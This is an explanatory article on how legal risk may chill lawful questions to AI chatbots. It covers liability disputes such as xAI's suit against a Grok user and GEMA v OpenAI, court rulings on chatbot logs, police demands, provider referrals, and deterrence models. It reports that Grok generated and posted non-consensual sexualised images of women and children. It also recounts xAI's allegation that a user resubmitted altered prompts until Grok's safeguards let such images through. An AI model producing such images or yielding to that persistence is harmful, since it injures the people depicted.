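# Chilling Effects on Users When Asking an AI System Carries Legal Risk

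## What legal risk does a person take on by asking an AI system?

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or inquiry because they fear legal or other consequences. American judges adopted the phrase in the 1950s and 1960s to describe the effect of rules that deterred people from saying things the rules did not forbid. The same worry now arises with AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. People ask these systems about illness, debt, crime, sex and work, and some of those questions can have legal consequences for the person asking.

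The asker is the person who types a request to an AI system, and the provider is the company that operates the system and holds its conversation records. Candour means how fully and truthfully an asker describes the situation behind a question. For example, a woman asking how much of a heart drug is dangerous shows more candour if she adds that her father took his tablets twice this morning, which will probably change the answer she needs. An oversight signal is information from real use that lets a provider, regulator or researcher notice misuse, harm or model faults. If twenty people tell a chatbot that its advice on the drug made a relative ill, their messages are an oversight signal, which exists only because they wrote openly about what happened.

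### Output liability and record risk

Output liability is legal responsibility for what an AI system produces or for how someone uses that output. If a café owner asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a well-known song and prints them on the menu, the song's publisher can object to the printing, regardless of who is responsible for the copy on the screen. Lawyers have faced the same kind of liability when judges sanctioned them for filing citations that a chatbot had invented.

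Record risk is the risk that somebody discloses a stored conversation and uses it against the person who wrote it. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get her deposit back and mentions that her dog scratched the floor. A year later, the landlord's lawyer demands the conversation as evidence. Her question was lawful and the answer did no harm, but what she said about the floor can now be used against her. US prosecutors have already used chatbot exchanges against Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a fraud case. Providers also sometimes report users to the police on their own initiative, which is called referral.

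Using these services normally leaves a record. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, a copyright judgment against OpenAI, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2025) noted that ChatGPT saves registered users' prompts and answers in a chat history. The risk from this record is separate from the risk of liability for the output. A refused request produces no output to be liable for, but it still leaves a record of what the person wanted. The café owner's request for lyrics also leaves a record, but it is unlikely that anybody would search for it, and the legal risk there comes from the menu.

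### How statutes and contracts divide output liability

Statutes, court rulings and terms of service help determine whether the user or the provider is legally responsible for an output, and they sometimes conflict.

Much of the legal risk is unsettled under American statutes. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people supply, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as such content. Peter Henderson, a legal scholar and computer scientist, noted in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested that generative AI would probably fall outside the protection. Salvaggio wrote in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (2026) that the question was still unsettled in January 2026, with some people wanting to extend Section 230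 to generative AI and the law's framers disagreeing. Salvaggio also cites the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks, who called the reach of existing laws on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images "pretty murky".

If the law shields the provider, an injured person who wants compensation can sue only the asker. A provider without immunity may still be able to blame the asker. Henderson foresaw that a company could argue that a user who got past its safeguards, through elaborate prompting or by retraining the model, broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

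Terms of service are a contract between the asker and the provider, so they do not bind a stranger whose song or photograph is at stake, and the provider cannot use them to cancel that stranger's claim. They can settle which of the two parties pays for such a claim, and they can give the provider grounds to close the asker's account or go to court.

### The user as the responsible party: X, Grok and Terry Harwood

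Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to one analysis that Salvaggio cites, about 6,700 such images appeared every hour. X's safety team responded by warning that anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

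X's terms of service dated 15 January 2026 make the same position part of its contract with users. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, holds a copy. The terms make users responsible for their content, including "any inputs, prompts, outputs, and/or information obtained or created through the Services", and require them to comply with all laws that apply to them or their content. The clause on responsibility covers outputs as fully as prompts, and it does not distinguish a person who sought something unlawful from one who asked an innocent question and received something unlawful in reply. The January warning was narrower, since it concerned people who make illegal content.

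The Star's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reported that xAI sued Terry Harwood in federal court in Texas in July 2026, alleging that he had breached its terms of service, and that authorities had arrested him in February. Maruf reported for CNN that he was arrested in South Carolina, along with three other men, on charges of sexually exploiting a minor. The criminal case is separate from the civil one, and the claims that follow are xAI's allegations.

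The fullest account of them is The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and "designed misleading prompts to circumvent Grok's built-in safeguards" to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images without the consent of the people in them. According to the company, the safeguards did block him, but he kept resubmitting altered prompts until something got through. xAI does not deny that Grok can produce such material, but argues that Harwood is responsible because he persisted in getting around the filters after they rejected his requests. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) notes that the complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's own version of the January warning and calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

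xAI wants damages of an unspecified amount and a permanent order keeping Harwood off the platform. It also wants him to cover its losses if any of the alleged victims sue the company, as Tech Brew reports. An ordinary reader of terms of service might easily miss this last demand, yet it is how a contract between two parties can leave an asker paying for a claim that a third person brought against the provider.

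The complaint also gives xAI's enforcement figures, which The Next Web stresses are the company's own, published in a lawsuit it chose to bring. xAI says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and that these led to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. That is about one arrest for every 290 reports, but the ratio is hard to interpret because one person can be behind many reports and an arrest can come months after a report. The figures don't show how many accounts xAI suspended or reported by mistake, which is what a lawful user would most want to know.

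The Next Web describes the suit against Harwood as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over what its own system produced, while The Star calls it one of the first. Microsoft sued a group in 2024 for producing harmful images with its tools, but it alleged stolen access keys and hacking, and Tech Brew found no evidence that Harwood hacked anything. xAI had also used its terms in court before. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company in January 2026, saying that Grok had made non-consensual images. xAI then brought its own suit, alleging that St. Clair had breached its terms by suing in New York, which she called "jurisdictional bullying". Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* lists xAI's suit under contract cases. The terms can therefore matter to people who complain about an output as well as to those who ask for it.

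xAI is meanwhile defending itself against the reverse argument. The British MP Jess Asato has brought a claim in London, the city of Baltimore has sued under consumer protection law, and prosecutors in Paris have opened an investigation. Nothing in the Harwood suit settles whether the company also bears responsibility for what Grok makes.

### The operator as the responsible party: *GEMA v OpenAI*

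The clearest ruling against holding users responsible comes from a German copyright case. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, and the models could reproduce them. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that users create the output and are responsible for it, because the chatbot produces text only in response to a prompt.

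The prompts in evidence were simple. GEMA's lawyers asked for the lyrics of a named song, or for its chorus, and then for the first and second verses. On 11 November 2025 the court held OpenAI separately liable for infringing two of the copyright holder's rights.

One right at issue was the right to make a work available to the public. OpenAI argued that the court should treat it like a search engine or a hosting platform, which is liable for other people's infringements only under extra conditions. The court disagreed. It found that OpenAI itself was giving the public access to the lyrics, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the model, and the prompts were too open-ended to determine any of the content.

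The other is the right to copy. Here German courts borrow from criminal law and ask who had *Tatherrschaft*, meaning control over the act. LG München I found that OpenAI had it, for much the same reasons, and held that a user does not become the copier merely by entering a prompt that triggers a copy. In an earlier case about internet radio recorders, the customer who recorded a song did count as the one making the copy. The court distinguished that case because OpenAI's models, unlike recording devices, shape the content of their output.

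The court added that OpenAI had not lost control to the user, though this could happen when a user provokes the output. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, also reads the passage to mean that control can pass to the user, but not through simple prompts like these. The remark about provocation did not affect the outcome because no provoked output was before the court, and the judges did not define provocation.

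The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) also described it as under appeal in August 2026. The regional court kept to its view on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose system generates music. According to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*, Suno too had argued that users were responsible for the prompts behind particular outputs. Pinsent Masons reports that the judges saw Suno, rather than the prompting user, as the main creator because fairly simple prompts repeatedly led to output identical or very similar to the originals. That ruling was also open to appeal.

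### Where the line falls for an asker

The Harwood complaint and the Munich judgment conflict less than they seem to, because xAI alleges false identities, misleading prompts and persistence after refusals, which is probably close to what the Munich judges meant by provocation. The disagreement is over ordinary requests, where X's terms make the user responsible for the output and the Munich ruling makes the operator responsible, at least in copyright and towards the rightsholder.

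An asker's legal risk therefore depends a good deal on how a court would describe their prompts. GEMA's lawyers had run some of their queries through customised versions of the chatbot, with instructions presenting it as an expert that knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them in full. The court still called the prompts simple, so some steering evidently leaves control with the operator. The facts that xAI alleges are at the other end of the range. A great deal of normal behaviour falls between the two, above all rewording a question after a refusal.

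Consider a nurse who asks what dose of a common painkiller is lethal. The chatbot declines, so she writes again and explains that she works on a ward and has a patient who may have taken too much. The log now shows a refusal, an altered prompt and an answer, as it would for someone inventing a ward in order to get the number. What separates them is whether the added context is true, and the provider usually has no way to check. The detail that makes her question candid is also the detail that could make it look like an attempt to get round a safeguard. (No court has treated a question like hers as provocation, and the Munich ruling was about copyright. The point is that the published rules do not tell her where she stands.)

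Users also don't see everything they are assumed to have controlled. Some image generators rewrite a user's prompt before passing it to the model, a practice Salvaggio calls shadow prompting, so the words that produced a picture may not be the ones the user typed.

If control did pass to the asker, they would not always be worse off. German law allows a natural person to make copies for private, non-commercial use, and the court denied OpenAI that exception because OpenAI is a company. An asker who counted as the copier might be able to invoke it, though the court had no reason to decide this. Even if the operator is liable for producing the lyrics, the café owner is not free to print them. Meese reports that GEMA also wants licence fees for what users do with outputs, such as making them available to the public.

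### Deterring crime and deterring lawful questions

Rules that penalise users exist to deter crime. If someone who meant to turn a neighbour's photograph into an abusive image reads about the Harwood suit and gives up the idea, the rule has worked, and nobody should count the missing request as a loss. A chilling effect, as defined here, concerns only lawful requests. It would include a mother who wants to know how such images are made because her daughter's classmates are sharing them, but decides not to ask. It would also include a mother who asks but is less candid, leaving out the classmates.

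American constitutional law gives some weight to a user's interest in getting answers from an AI system. Stanford HAI cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that interfered with mail delivery of "communist political propaganda" and Justice William Brennan wrote that the right to receive information is fundamental. Henderson and two co-authors argue from this that users have a right to hear what AI systems produce. But the First Amendment restrains the government, so it would give a user an argument against a statute that punished her question, and much less of one against a company that closed her account under its terms.

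The distinction also affects what counts as evidence of a chilling effect. If Grok received fewer image requests after the January warning, the drop alone would not be enough, because people who had been making illegal images had good reason to stop. Researchers would need to know whether people the warning never threatened also made fewer lawful requests, such as asking how to get an abusive image taken down.

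## How can a chatbot conversation be used against the person who wrote it?

Police can find a chatbot conversation on the user's phone or computer, or demand it from the provider. An opponent in a lawsuit can request it too, and providers sometimes report users to the authorities without being asked. Two Washington Post reporters counted 12 court cases from the two years before August 2026 in which someone had cited chatbot logs (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). They worked from public records and local news stories, so 12 is a minimum. Police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they obtain in court, and a conversation that only gave detectives a lead might never appear in a court file.

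### Searches of the asker's own devices

US police generally need a warrant to search a home or a phone without permission. A judge issues one after finding probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The person being searched usually knows, because officers come to the door or take the phone.

Police often search a phone without a judge's approval because its owner consents. Michael Price, a litigation director at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree when police ask: "They shouldn't, but they do." A student in Springfield, Missouri, whom police suspected of damaging 17 parked cars, let officers search his phone. They found that on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. His messages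 came close to a confession, but an officer with permission to look through someone's apps can also read whatever else is there.

### *United States v. Heppner*

The best-known ruling on chatbot records followed a search of this kind. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defence, and he later shared the reports with them. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home under a warrant and seized about 31 documents that recorded the exchanges. His lawyers claimed the documents were legally protected, and the prosecutors asked the court to reject the claim.

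The defence claimed privilege and work-product protection. Privilege keeps certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit or trial, including notes never sent to a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims, first from the bench in Manhattan on 10 February and then in a written opinion a week later. He knew of no earlier US case that had presented the question.

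Attorney-client privilege covers a communication only if it is between client and lawyer, is confidential, and is made for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents lacked at least two of these three elements.

Rakoff first noted that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to defeat the privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using a word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor isn't privileged in itself either. He also quoted an article by Ira Robbins, who holds that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship".

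Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy to conclude that Heppner could not reasonably have expected his exchanges to stay confidential. The policy, which users accept, allowed Anthropic to collect prompts and answers, train its models on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.

Rakoff called the purpose of the exchanges a closer question, since Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them. But they had not directed him to do it, so the issue for Rakoff was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give such advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Rakoff said the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. The chatbot might then have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when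 a lawyer brings one in to help with a case.

Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not help Heppner, because handing a lawyer an unprivileged document does not make it privileged. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This may be the most important part of the opinion for ordinary clients, because on this view someone who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained could lose the email's privilege.

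The work-product claim failed because Rakoff takes the doctrine to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither asked for the documents nor put their own strategy into them. Rakoff declined to follow a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge in the same district that the doctrine can cover what a client prepares without a lawyer's direction. Heppner also pointed to a rule of criminal procedure under which defendants need not hand over their own defence documents during pretrial disclosure. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply, because agents had seized the papers under a warrant and nobody had asked Heppner to produce them. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that Heppner was convicted in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

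The main published criticism comes from Curl and Kshirsagar, in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026). They accept the result, because Heppner would also have had no privilege if he had searched Google for defence strategies or told a well-informed friend about his case. They object to Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality, which he did not need once he had found that Claude was not a lawyer. They write that Google's and Microsoft's office software comes with terms similar to Anthropic's, and that courts do not treat a client's use of cloud storage as giving up privilege so long as the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep the files confidential. They also cite a 2024 appeals court ruling that Google's terms of service did not take away a user's reasonable expectation that his email was private from the government.

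The email ruling is only an analogy, because an expectation of privacy against a government search is not the same as privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar's criticism is strongest for a client who doesn't speak English and uses an AI translator to write to her lawyer. She is writing to a lawyer for legal advice, so the privacy policy is the only one of Rakoff's grounds that could defeat her claim to privilege. They point out that a client who can pay a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour keeps the privilege.

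### Warner and the later rulings

On the day of Rakoff's oral ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached the opposite conclusion about work product. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a lawsuit against the company Gilbarco. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, the defendants demanded "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. She objected that she had used ChatGPT only to help draft text and that the other side "cannot discover what I think".

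Patti refused the demand. In passages quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI* (2026), he reasoned that a litigant gives up work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere". He also warned, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, that the defendants' view would nullify the protection in nearly every modern drafting environment. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege. The two rulings are compatible to that extent, but Rakoff, unlike Patti, treated typing into a chatbot as telling a third party.

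Later courts have mostly sided with Patti on work product. In March, Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) distinguished Heppner's case in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a discrimination suit brought by a man representing himself in Colorado. Heppner's case was criminal, she reasoned, whereas the federal rule for civil cases protects what a party prepares as well as what a lawyer prepares. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyer, while someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. She also disagreed with Rakoff about privacy. Because chatbots "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to disclose sensitive things, she wrote, users can reasonably expect some confidentiality even if they know that a company stores what they type. The plaintiff still had to name the AI tool he had used, and she barred him from entering the defendant's confidential information into mainstream chatbots.

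In June the Texas Business Court extended work-product protection to a businessman's ChatGPT conversations. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations in private before ruling that a non-lawyer's exchanges can qualify if he prepared them in anticipation of litigation. According to Kelly, Pencook and colleagues' *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026), the plaintiff still had to disclose which of the other side's documents had gone into ChatGPT.

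A federal court in Florida was more cautious in October. In *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, the defendant wanted to shield all communications with AI platforms (Crowell & Moring, *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2026). The court accepted that the doctrine can cover such material even when no lawyer directed the work, but it required evidence that the defendant had prepared each document for litigation.

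That requirement excludes most of what people ask chatbots. The tenant from the earlier example, who mentioned her dog and the scratched floor, might argue that she was preparing for a dispute over her deposit. If she had asked how to repair the floor a month before moving out, she would have no such argument. Someone who asked about a rash, a debt or a drinking problem two years before ending up in court over it wouldn't have one either.

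Lawyers have responded to the uncertainty by warning clients against confiding in chatbots. More than a dozen large American firms have issued advice on AI use since Heppner's case, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*, and one firm warned in a client contract that sharing legal advice with a chatbot could destroy attorney-client privilege.

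### Government demands to the provider

An agency that cannot access a suspect's device, or does not want to alert the suspect, can request data from the chatbot's provider. Investigators can get non-content data from OpenAI, such as a user's name, email address and payment details, with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. To get content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what the chatbot produced in response, they need a search warrant or something similar, which requires a judge to find probable cause. In an emergency, OpenAI itself decides whether to disclose data, and may do so if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

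OpenAI publishes counts every half-year. The newest are on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794 in half a year. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* puts it at 71 for the second half of 2024. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that OpenAI disclosed data from "more than 80 accounts" in the second half of 2025, which matches only the count for disclosures of content. Including names, payment details and the single emergency, the number is as high as 392, or somewhat lower if some accounts were counted more than once. Even 392 is about one account for every two million ChatGPT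 users, based on Pfefferkorn's figure of 800 million.

These counts leave out a lot. For 2026, OpenAI has published how many requests it received but not how many it granted or how many accounts they involved. It did not break the requests down by country or suspected offence for either period, or report how many of the users turned out to have done nothing wrong. US law allows companies to report national security demands only in broad bands, and OpenAI's band for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. The counts also exclude device searches and demands from private litigants.

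OpenAI has a policy on notifying users of legal demands, but it does not publish how many users it has notified. A court can also forbid the company from telling a user about a demand. Someone who doesn't know about a warrant can't challenge it, so Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight the demand on the user's behalf.

### Warrants for whoever typed a prompt

With a reverse warrant, police start with a search term or a place, rather than a suspect as in most warrants, and ask a company who typed the term or was there. Police have served many reverse warrants on Google, and Pfefferkorn describes the first known warrant of a similar kind for ChatGPT, which Forbes reported in 2025.

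Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites for child sexual abuse material. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator described his use of ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. The government used that text to obtain a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the person who had entered the prompts and to hand over his payment data and other conversations. OpenAI appears to have complied by sending a spreadsheet.

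Pfefferkorn largely accepts this warrant, because the text was so specific that it was unlikely to match a second account and there was ample reason to link its author to the crime. She is more concerned about the warrants that could follow. A warrant for everyone who searched for a certain street address might identify an arsonist, but it would also identify party guests and a pizza delivery driver. Similarly, after a suspicious overdose death, police might seek the names of everyone in the city who had asked a chatbot about a dangerous dose of the drug. That list would include the woman in the earlier example, whose father had taken his heart tablets twice. Nobody had suspected her of anything, but her candour about the double dose would draw attention to her.

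Whether a judge would sign such a warrant is uncertain. OpenAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn quotes it, requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which a list of search terms does not do. A company can also make itself unable to hand over the data, as Google did when it faced so many location warrants that it stopped storing Android users' location history.

### Discovery in civil lawsuits

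In an American civil case, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. The lawyers usually agree between themselves on what to hand over, and a judge decides if they disagree. The material must be relevant and the burden of producing it proportionate, a standard much easier to meet than probable cause. A party to the case will know about the demand but may not know how far it will reach.

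Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a teenager who sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, saying their apps had harmed his mental health. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put them in the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about the settlement money. He had done nothing wrong by asking. His lawyers say the conversations had no bearing on how the case ended, but they are still public.

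In the second, less sympathetic case they describe, a Michigan tyre salesman being sued by his former employer had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could retrieve an email he had deleted. His own lawyer had volunteered a complete search of his devices to show openness. In August the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information and ordered him to pay part of the employer's legal fees.

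Both of these people were parties to their cases, but the copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft involves the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) reports that on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to retain all ChatGPT user queries, overriding the company's own privacy policies. Until that duty ended in September 2025, users could not be sure that a conversation they had deleted was gone.

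The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and the court ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million with names and similar details removed. National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) treats the order as part of the same trend as Heppner's case. Rakoff cited a ruling of 5 January 2026 in the copyright litigation for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business.

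This order poses little danger to any one user. Twenty million conversations can come from at most 20 million people, a fortieth of the 800 million who use ChatGPT, and the publishers are looking for evidence against OpenAI. But even with names removed, the details of a conversation can identify the user. If the tenant's conversation were in the sample, her landlord would probably recognise the dog, the floor and the deposit.

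In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search the content of ChatGPT's outputs. If the second accusation is true, it also matters for reverse warrants, because Pfefferkorn had asked whether OpenAI can find an account from a piece of text alone.

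### Referral by the provider

A provider can refer a user to the police without a judge's approval. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's practice. Automated systems scan what users write and flag possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

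The criteria are deliberately flexible, and a user can meet them without mentioning a target, a method or a time. OpenAI does not say whether it tells users when it refers them to the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no comparable way to contest a referral. Staff also read conversations they go on to dismiss, so many more people will have their conversations read than will be referred.

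In August an OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how often the company had reported users. On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement omitted the countries and agencies involved, how many referrals concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, and any figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals are increasing. They may well be, because OpenAI promised to be more proactive after shootings by ChatGPT users, including one in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose alleged perpetrator it had banned but not reported. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed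 to publishing referrals by country.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are separate and far more numerous. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. US law requires providers to report such material when they find it, so OpenAI has less discretion over these reports than over its referrals about violence.

Known cases show why a provider would want to report users to law enforcement. In May 2026, OpenAI alerted the FBI to a Florida man who, according to police, had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Officers found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, as Waldvogel and De Vynck report.

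A Brazilian case is harder to judge. OpenAI gave the FBI information about a farmer who, according to the accusation, had spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed it to the Brazilian authorities, who held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies the man's guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, discouraged him or been helping him with a story.

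## Why would legal risk stop people from asking lawful questions?

Police, courts and providers have acted on the chatbot conversations of a small number of people. There is a chilling effect only if other people, who have done nothing wrong, hold back from asking lawful questions. Legal scholars have mostly explained this by saying that people weigh the risk of punishment, while psychologists have studied how people behave when they feel watched.

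### Fear of a mistaken punishment

The standard legal account comes from the constitutional scholar Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Legal rules are imprecise, and the people who apply them make mistakes. Someone who knows that her words are lawful must therefore still allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise, and for the cost of defending herself even if she wins. If she would lose less by keeping quiet, a rational person keeps quiet. Schauer treated this as a branch of decision theory and distinguished it from benign deterrence, in which people are discouraged from doing something the law forbids.

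*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) gives the 1964 libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan* as a classic example of a chilling effect. The Supreme Court reasoned that if critics of officials had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim, they would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and hold back even true claims, for fear of being unable to prove them or afford the trial. The nurse who asked about a lethal dose of painkiller has a similar problem, because she can't be sure that whoever reads the log will believe her reason.

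### When uncertain rules deter too much

Uncertainty can also make people less careful, because they may get away with breaking the law. The usual reference on which effect is stronger is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Calfee and Craswell set out the mathematics in a 1985 working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*.

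Their working paper uses the example of a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway earns more by running more trains and spending less on equipment that catches sparks. If a court finds that it took too much risk, it must pay for the damage, but it doesn't know in advance where the court will draw the line. Call the level of risk x, the expected harm to the neighbours H(x), and the chance that the court will find against the railway F(x). The best level for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would cost the neighbours exactly as much as it earned the railway. At that point, the railway's own gain from taking slightly more risk is

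[1 − F(x*)] × H′(x*) − F′(x*) × H(x*)

where the prime marks how fast a quantity rises with x. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the railway expects to get away with, which tempts it to be careless. The part after it is the cost of being more likely to have to pay for all the damage, which makes it cautious. If caution outweighs temptation, the railway takes less risk than would be best for everyone.

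Calfee and Craswell show that a court's errors don't cancel out, even if they are equally likely in both directions. When the court's line falls on average at x*, the railway may still be too careful or too careless. A dislike of risk pushes it towards caution, and so does a penalty that jumps as soon as the railway crosses the line. If the railway had to pay only for the damage beyond what the law allowed, the incentive for excessive caution would disappear, and uncertainty would only make it careless.

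The penalties an asker fears, such as a closed account or an arrest, tend to be about the same size however slightly the person overstepped. For a fixed penalty K, Calfee and Craswell's expression becomes H′(x*) − K × F′(x*). Now let x be how much a person reveals in a lawful question that harms nobody. H′ is zero, so the penalty can only lead her to reveal less.

The strength of that push depends on F′, which is how much she can lower the chance of trouble by holding back, rather than on how high the chance is to begin with. Leaving out a detail gains her nothing if she believes the police read every conversation alike, but it helps if she believes a scanner looks for alarming content and the detail might trigger it. OpenAI does scan conversations this way.

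In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that uncertainty can hurt people even when they hardly change what they do. A business that had already chosen the best course gains little by adjusting it slightly, but still faces a greater risk of a regulator's disapproval. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) says that greater legal uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that those who stray further from the rule are more likely to face it. Their model assumes that firms are indifferent to risk, so it applies only roughly to a worried individual. But it suggests that legal risk could harm users even if the number of questions stayed the same, because some might ask anyway and worry about it.

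### A worked example

A simple model of the asker's choice is that a person asks if

b > pL + c

where b is what the answer is worth to her, p is the chance of legal trouble as she perceives it, L is what the trouble would cost her, and c is the cost of precautions, such as rewriting the question without names.

Suppose that a waiter has not declared two years of cash tips and wants to know how to put this right. An answer is worth $40 to him, because otherwise he would spend an evening reading tax guidance. Describing his situation without naming the restaurant takes $5 worth of effort. He thinks that if the conversation ever reached the wrong person, it would cost him $20,000 in penalties and lawyers' fees. (All of these numbers are invented.)

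If he puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, his expected loss is $20. Adding the $5 of effort, asking costs him $25 and brings him $40, so he asks. Then he reads about a man whose ChatGPT messages ended up in court, and the chance starts to feel more like 1 in 400. His expected loss rises to $50 and the total cost to $55, so he doesn't ask. The break-even probability is (40 − 5)/20,000, or about 1 in 570. Few people could tell whether a risk like this is above or below 1 in 570, so a single news story could easily change the decision.

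He can make the same comparison for each fact he might include. Mentioning that the tips go back two years is worthwhile only if it improves the answer by more than it adds to pL. If one fact carries most of the risk, he can leave it out and still get a partly useful answer. The provider then sees a question about tips, but a less candid one.

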